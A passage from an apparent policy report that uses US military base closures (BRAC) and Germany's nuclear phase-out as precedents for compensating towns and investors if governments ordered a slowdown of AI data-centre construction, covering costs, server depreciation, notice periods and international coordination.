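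Normally, members of Congress with threatened local bases can support one another's exceptions until little is left to close. Under BRAC, once the list reached Congress, a member could save one base only by persuading Congress to save them all, and most members had no reason to agree. Members could also vote against the list and tell their constituents they had fought it, knowing the closures would happen anyway.

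Affected towns could write a redevelopment plan, which the Defense Department had to take seriously, and receive grants and advice. The department could also sell them the land cheaply, or give it to them, if they agreed to use it to create jobs. This help didn't guarantee a new employer, but it gave local leaders an alternative to resisting the closure.

Congress authorised five rounds of base closures, in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. Together they selected 424 bases or parts of bases for closure or realignment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025). By 2020 the Defense Department had spent $64.5 billion on the five rounds, about 50 percent more than the commissions had expected. The department estimates that they save $12 billion a year, which would recover the cost in under six years.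 But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, doubts that estimate because the department did not keep complete records.

### Why there has been no round since 2005

The 2005 round damaged BRAC's reputation. It closed 24 major bases and cut about 12,000 civilian jobs, according to GAO. The upfront cost rose from $21 billion to $35.1 billion, mostly because of extra construction. GAO later calculated that the expected savings over 20 years had fallen from $36 billion to $9.9 billion. The Defense Department had used the round to reorganise and modernise the military as well as to save money.

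*Base Instincts* (2025), a report by Taxpayers for Common Sense, which wants another round of closures, attributes the lack of one to those costs and to fears for local economies. By 2005 it was also harder to argue that bases had to close. The first four rounds came as the Cold War was ending and the military was shrinking, but by then defence budgets were steady or growing.

The Defense Department asked for a new round of base closures every year from 2012 to 2017, and Congress refused each time. In 2017 the department estimated that about a fifth of its infrastructure was surplus, though GAO criticised its method. Some towns with bases would have preferred another round. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, their lobby group told Congress to "do a BRAC" (a round of closures) because it thought gradually losing jobs and staff was worse. In 2018 Congress created a voluntary alternative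 that let a governor nominate a base for closure with local support, but no governor had done so by April 2019.

Congress remains protective of military facilities. In June 2026, House members tried to stop the closure of military hospitals and clinics (Kime, 2026, *Draft defense bill would halt cuts, closures of military health facilities*). In August, the Pentagon asked for authority to sell its property, partly to pay for AI data centres (Bennet, 2026, *DOW Submits Legislative Proposal to Sell Military Property to Fund Golden Dome*). By October, it was inviting states to compete for the first new domestic base since the 1980s (Federal News Network, 2026, *Pentagon wants states to bid on the 'next great American base'*), much as states have competed for data centres.

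### What would carry over to data centres

| | German nuclear plants | US military bases | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent jobs | Typically hundreds per plant | Often thousands, including troops | About 50 at a typical Virginia site, hundreds on the largest campuses |
| What others can reuse | Site and grid connection, after years of dismantling | Land, housing and runways, often after a clean-up | Land, buildings, power supply and, for a few years, chips |
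| Investors' legal protection | Constitutional property rights and, for Vattenfall, a treaty | Little needed, since the government was the owner | Varies with the contract, local law and any treaty |
| Foreign partners | Sweden, as Vattenfall's owner | None in the domestic rounds | Central in the UAE, minor in Virginia |

The 1977 law now applies only to bases with at least 300 civilian jobs, far more than a typical data centre has. Neither precedent is much of a guide to the effect on construction workers, who outnumber a data centre's permanent staff. Dismantling a reactor or cleaning up a base creates some work, whereas a ban on new data centres would mostly end construction work.

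Aid to towns would be cheap compared with what companies have invested. For example, replacing the $40.6 million a year that Abilene and its county hope to collect from Stargate would cost about $406 million over ten years, less than 1 percent of the campus's planned cost. The government would probably have to help schools and construction workers too. A programme for data centres might need to pay companies, as Germany's settlement did, and also aid towns, as BRAC did, because the companies can sue and the towns can lobby.

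A commission could also help to share out the losses, for example by choosing which projects to stop once Congress had capped new computing capacity. But BRAC commissions decided which bases to close, not whether the country needed a smaller military. A similar commission for data centres would be of little use to a government that had not yet won support for a slowdown.

### Faster ageing and foreign competition

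Timing would affect compensation for a data centre far more than it did for a nuclear plant, because a reactor can run for decades while servers last only about five years. In the 100-megawatt example used for Virginia, equipment made up about $2 billion of the cost. If the equipment loses value evenly, it will be worth about $1.2 billion after two years and nothing after five.

A government that gave two years' notice could therefore reduce what it might owe for equipment by 40 percent, as long as it stopped the operator from buying replacements in the meantime. The saving would be smaller if the slowdown made old chips scarce and valuable. The owner might also sell the chips to a data centre abroad, which would reduce its losses but do little to slow AI.

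Germany took almost ten years to reach a settlement after its 2011 decision, and the 2005 BRAC round took about ten years from authorisation to completion. A data centre could go through two sets of servers in that time. So to use either method for AI, a government would need to agree the rules in advance, perhaps by stating in the original deal what a developer would receive if officials ordered a slowdown.

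Germany and the United States could also act alone. Closing a German reactor removed the danger from that reactor whatever France did, and Congress had authority over every base on the list. But a country that closes its data centres may send the work abroad. Several governments could copy BRAC by combining their cuts in a single agreement, so each could show its voters what the others were giving up. However, BRAC closures went ahead unless Congress stopped them, while a treaty binds only the countries that choose to join. Compensation would be harder too. Washington paid American towns from its own budget, but it might see no reason to do the same for Abu Dhabi.
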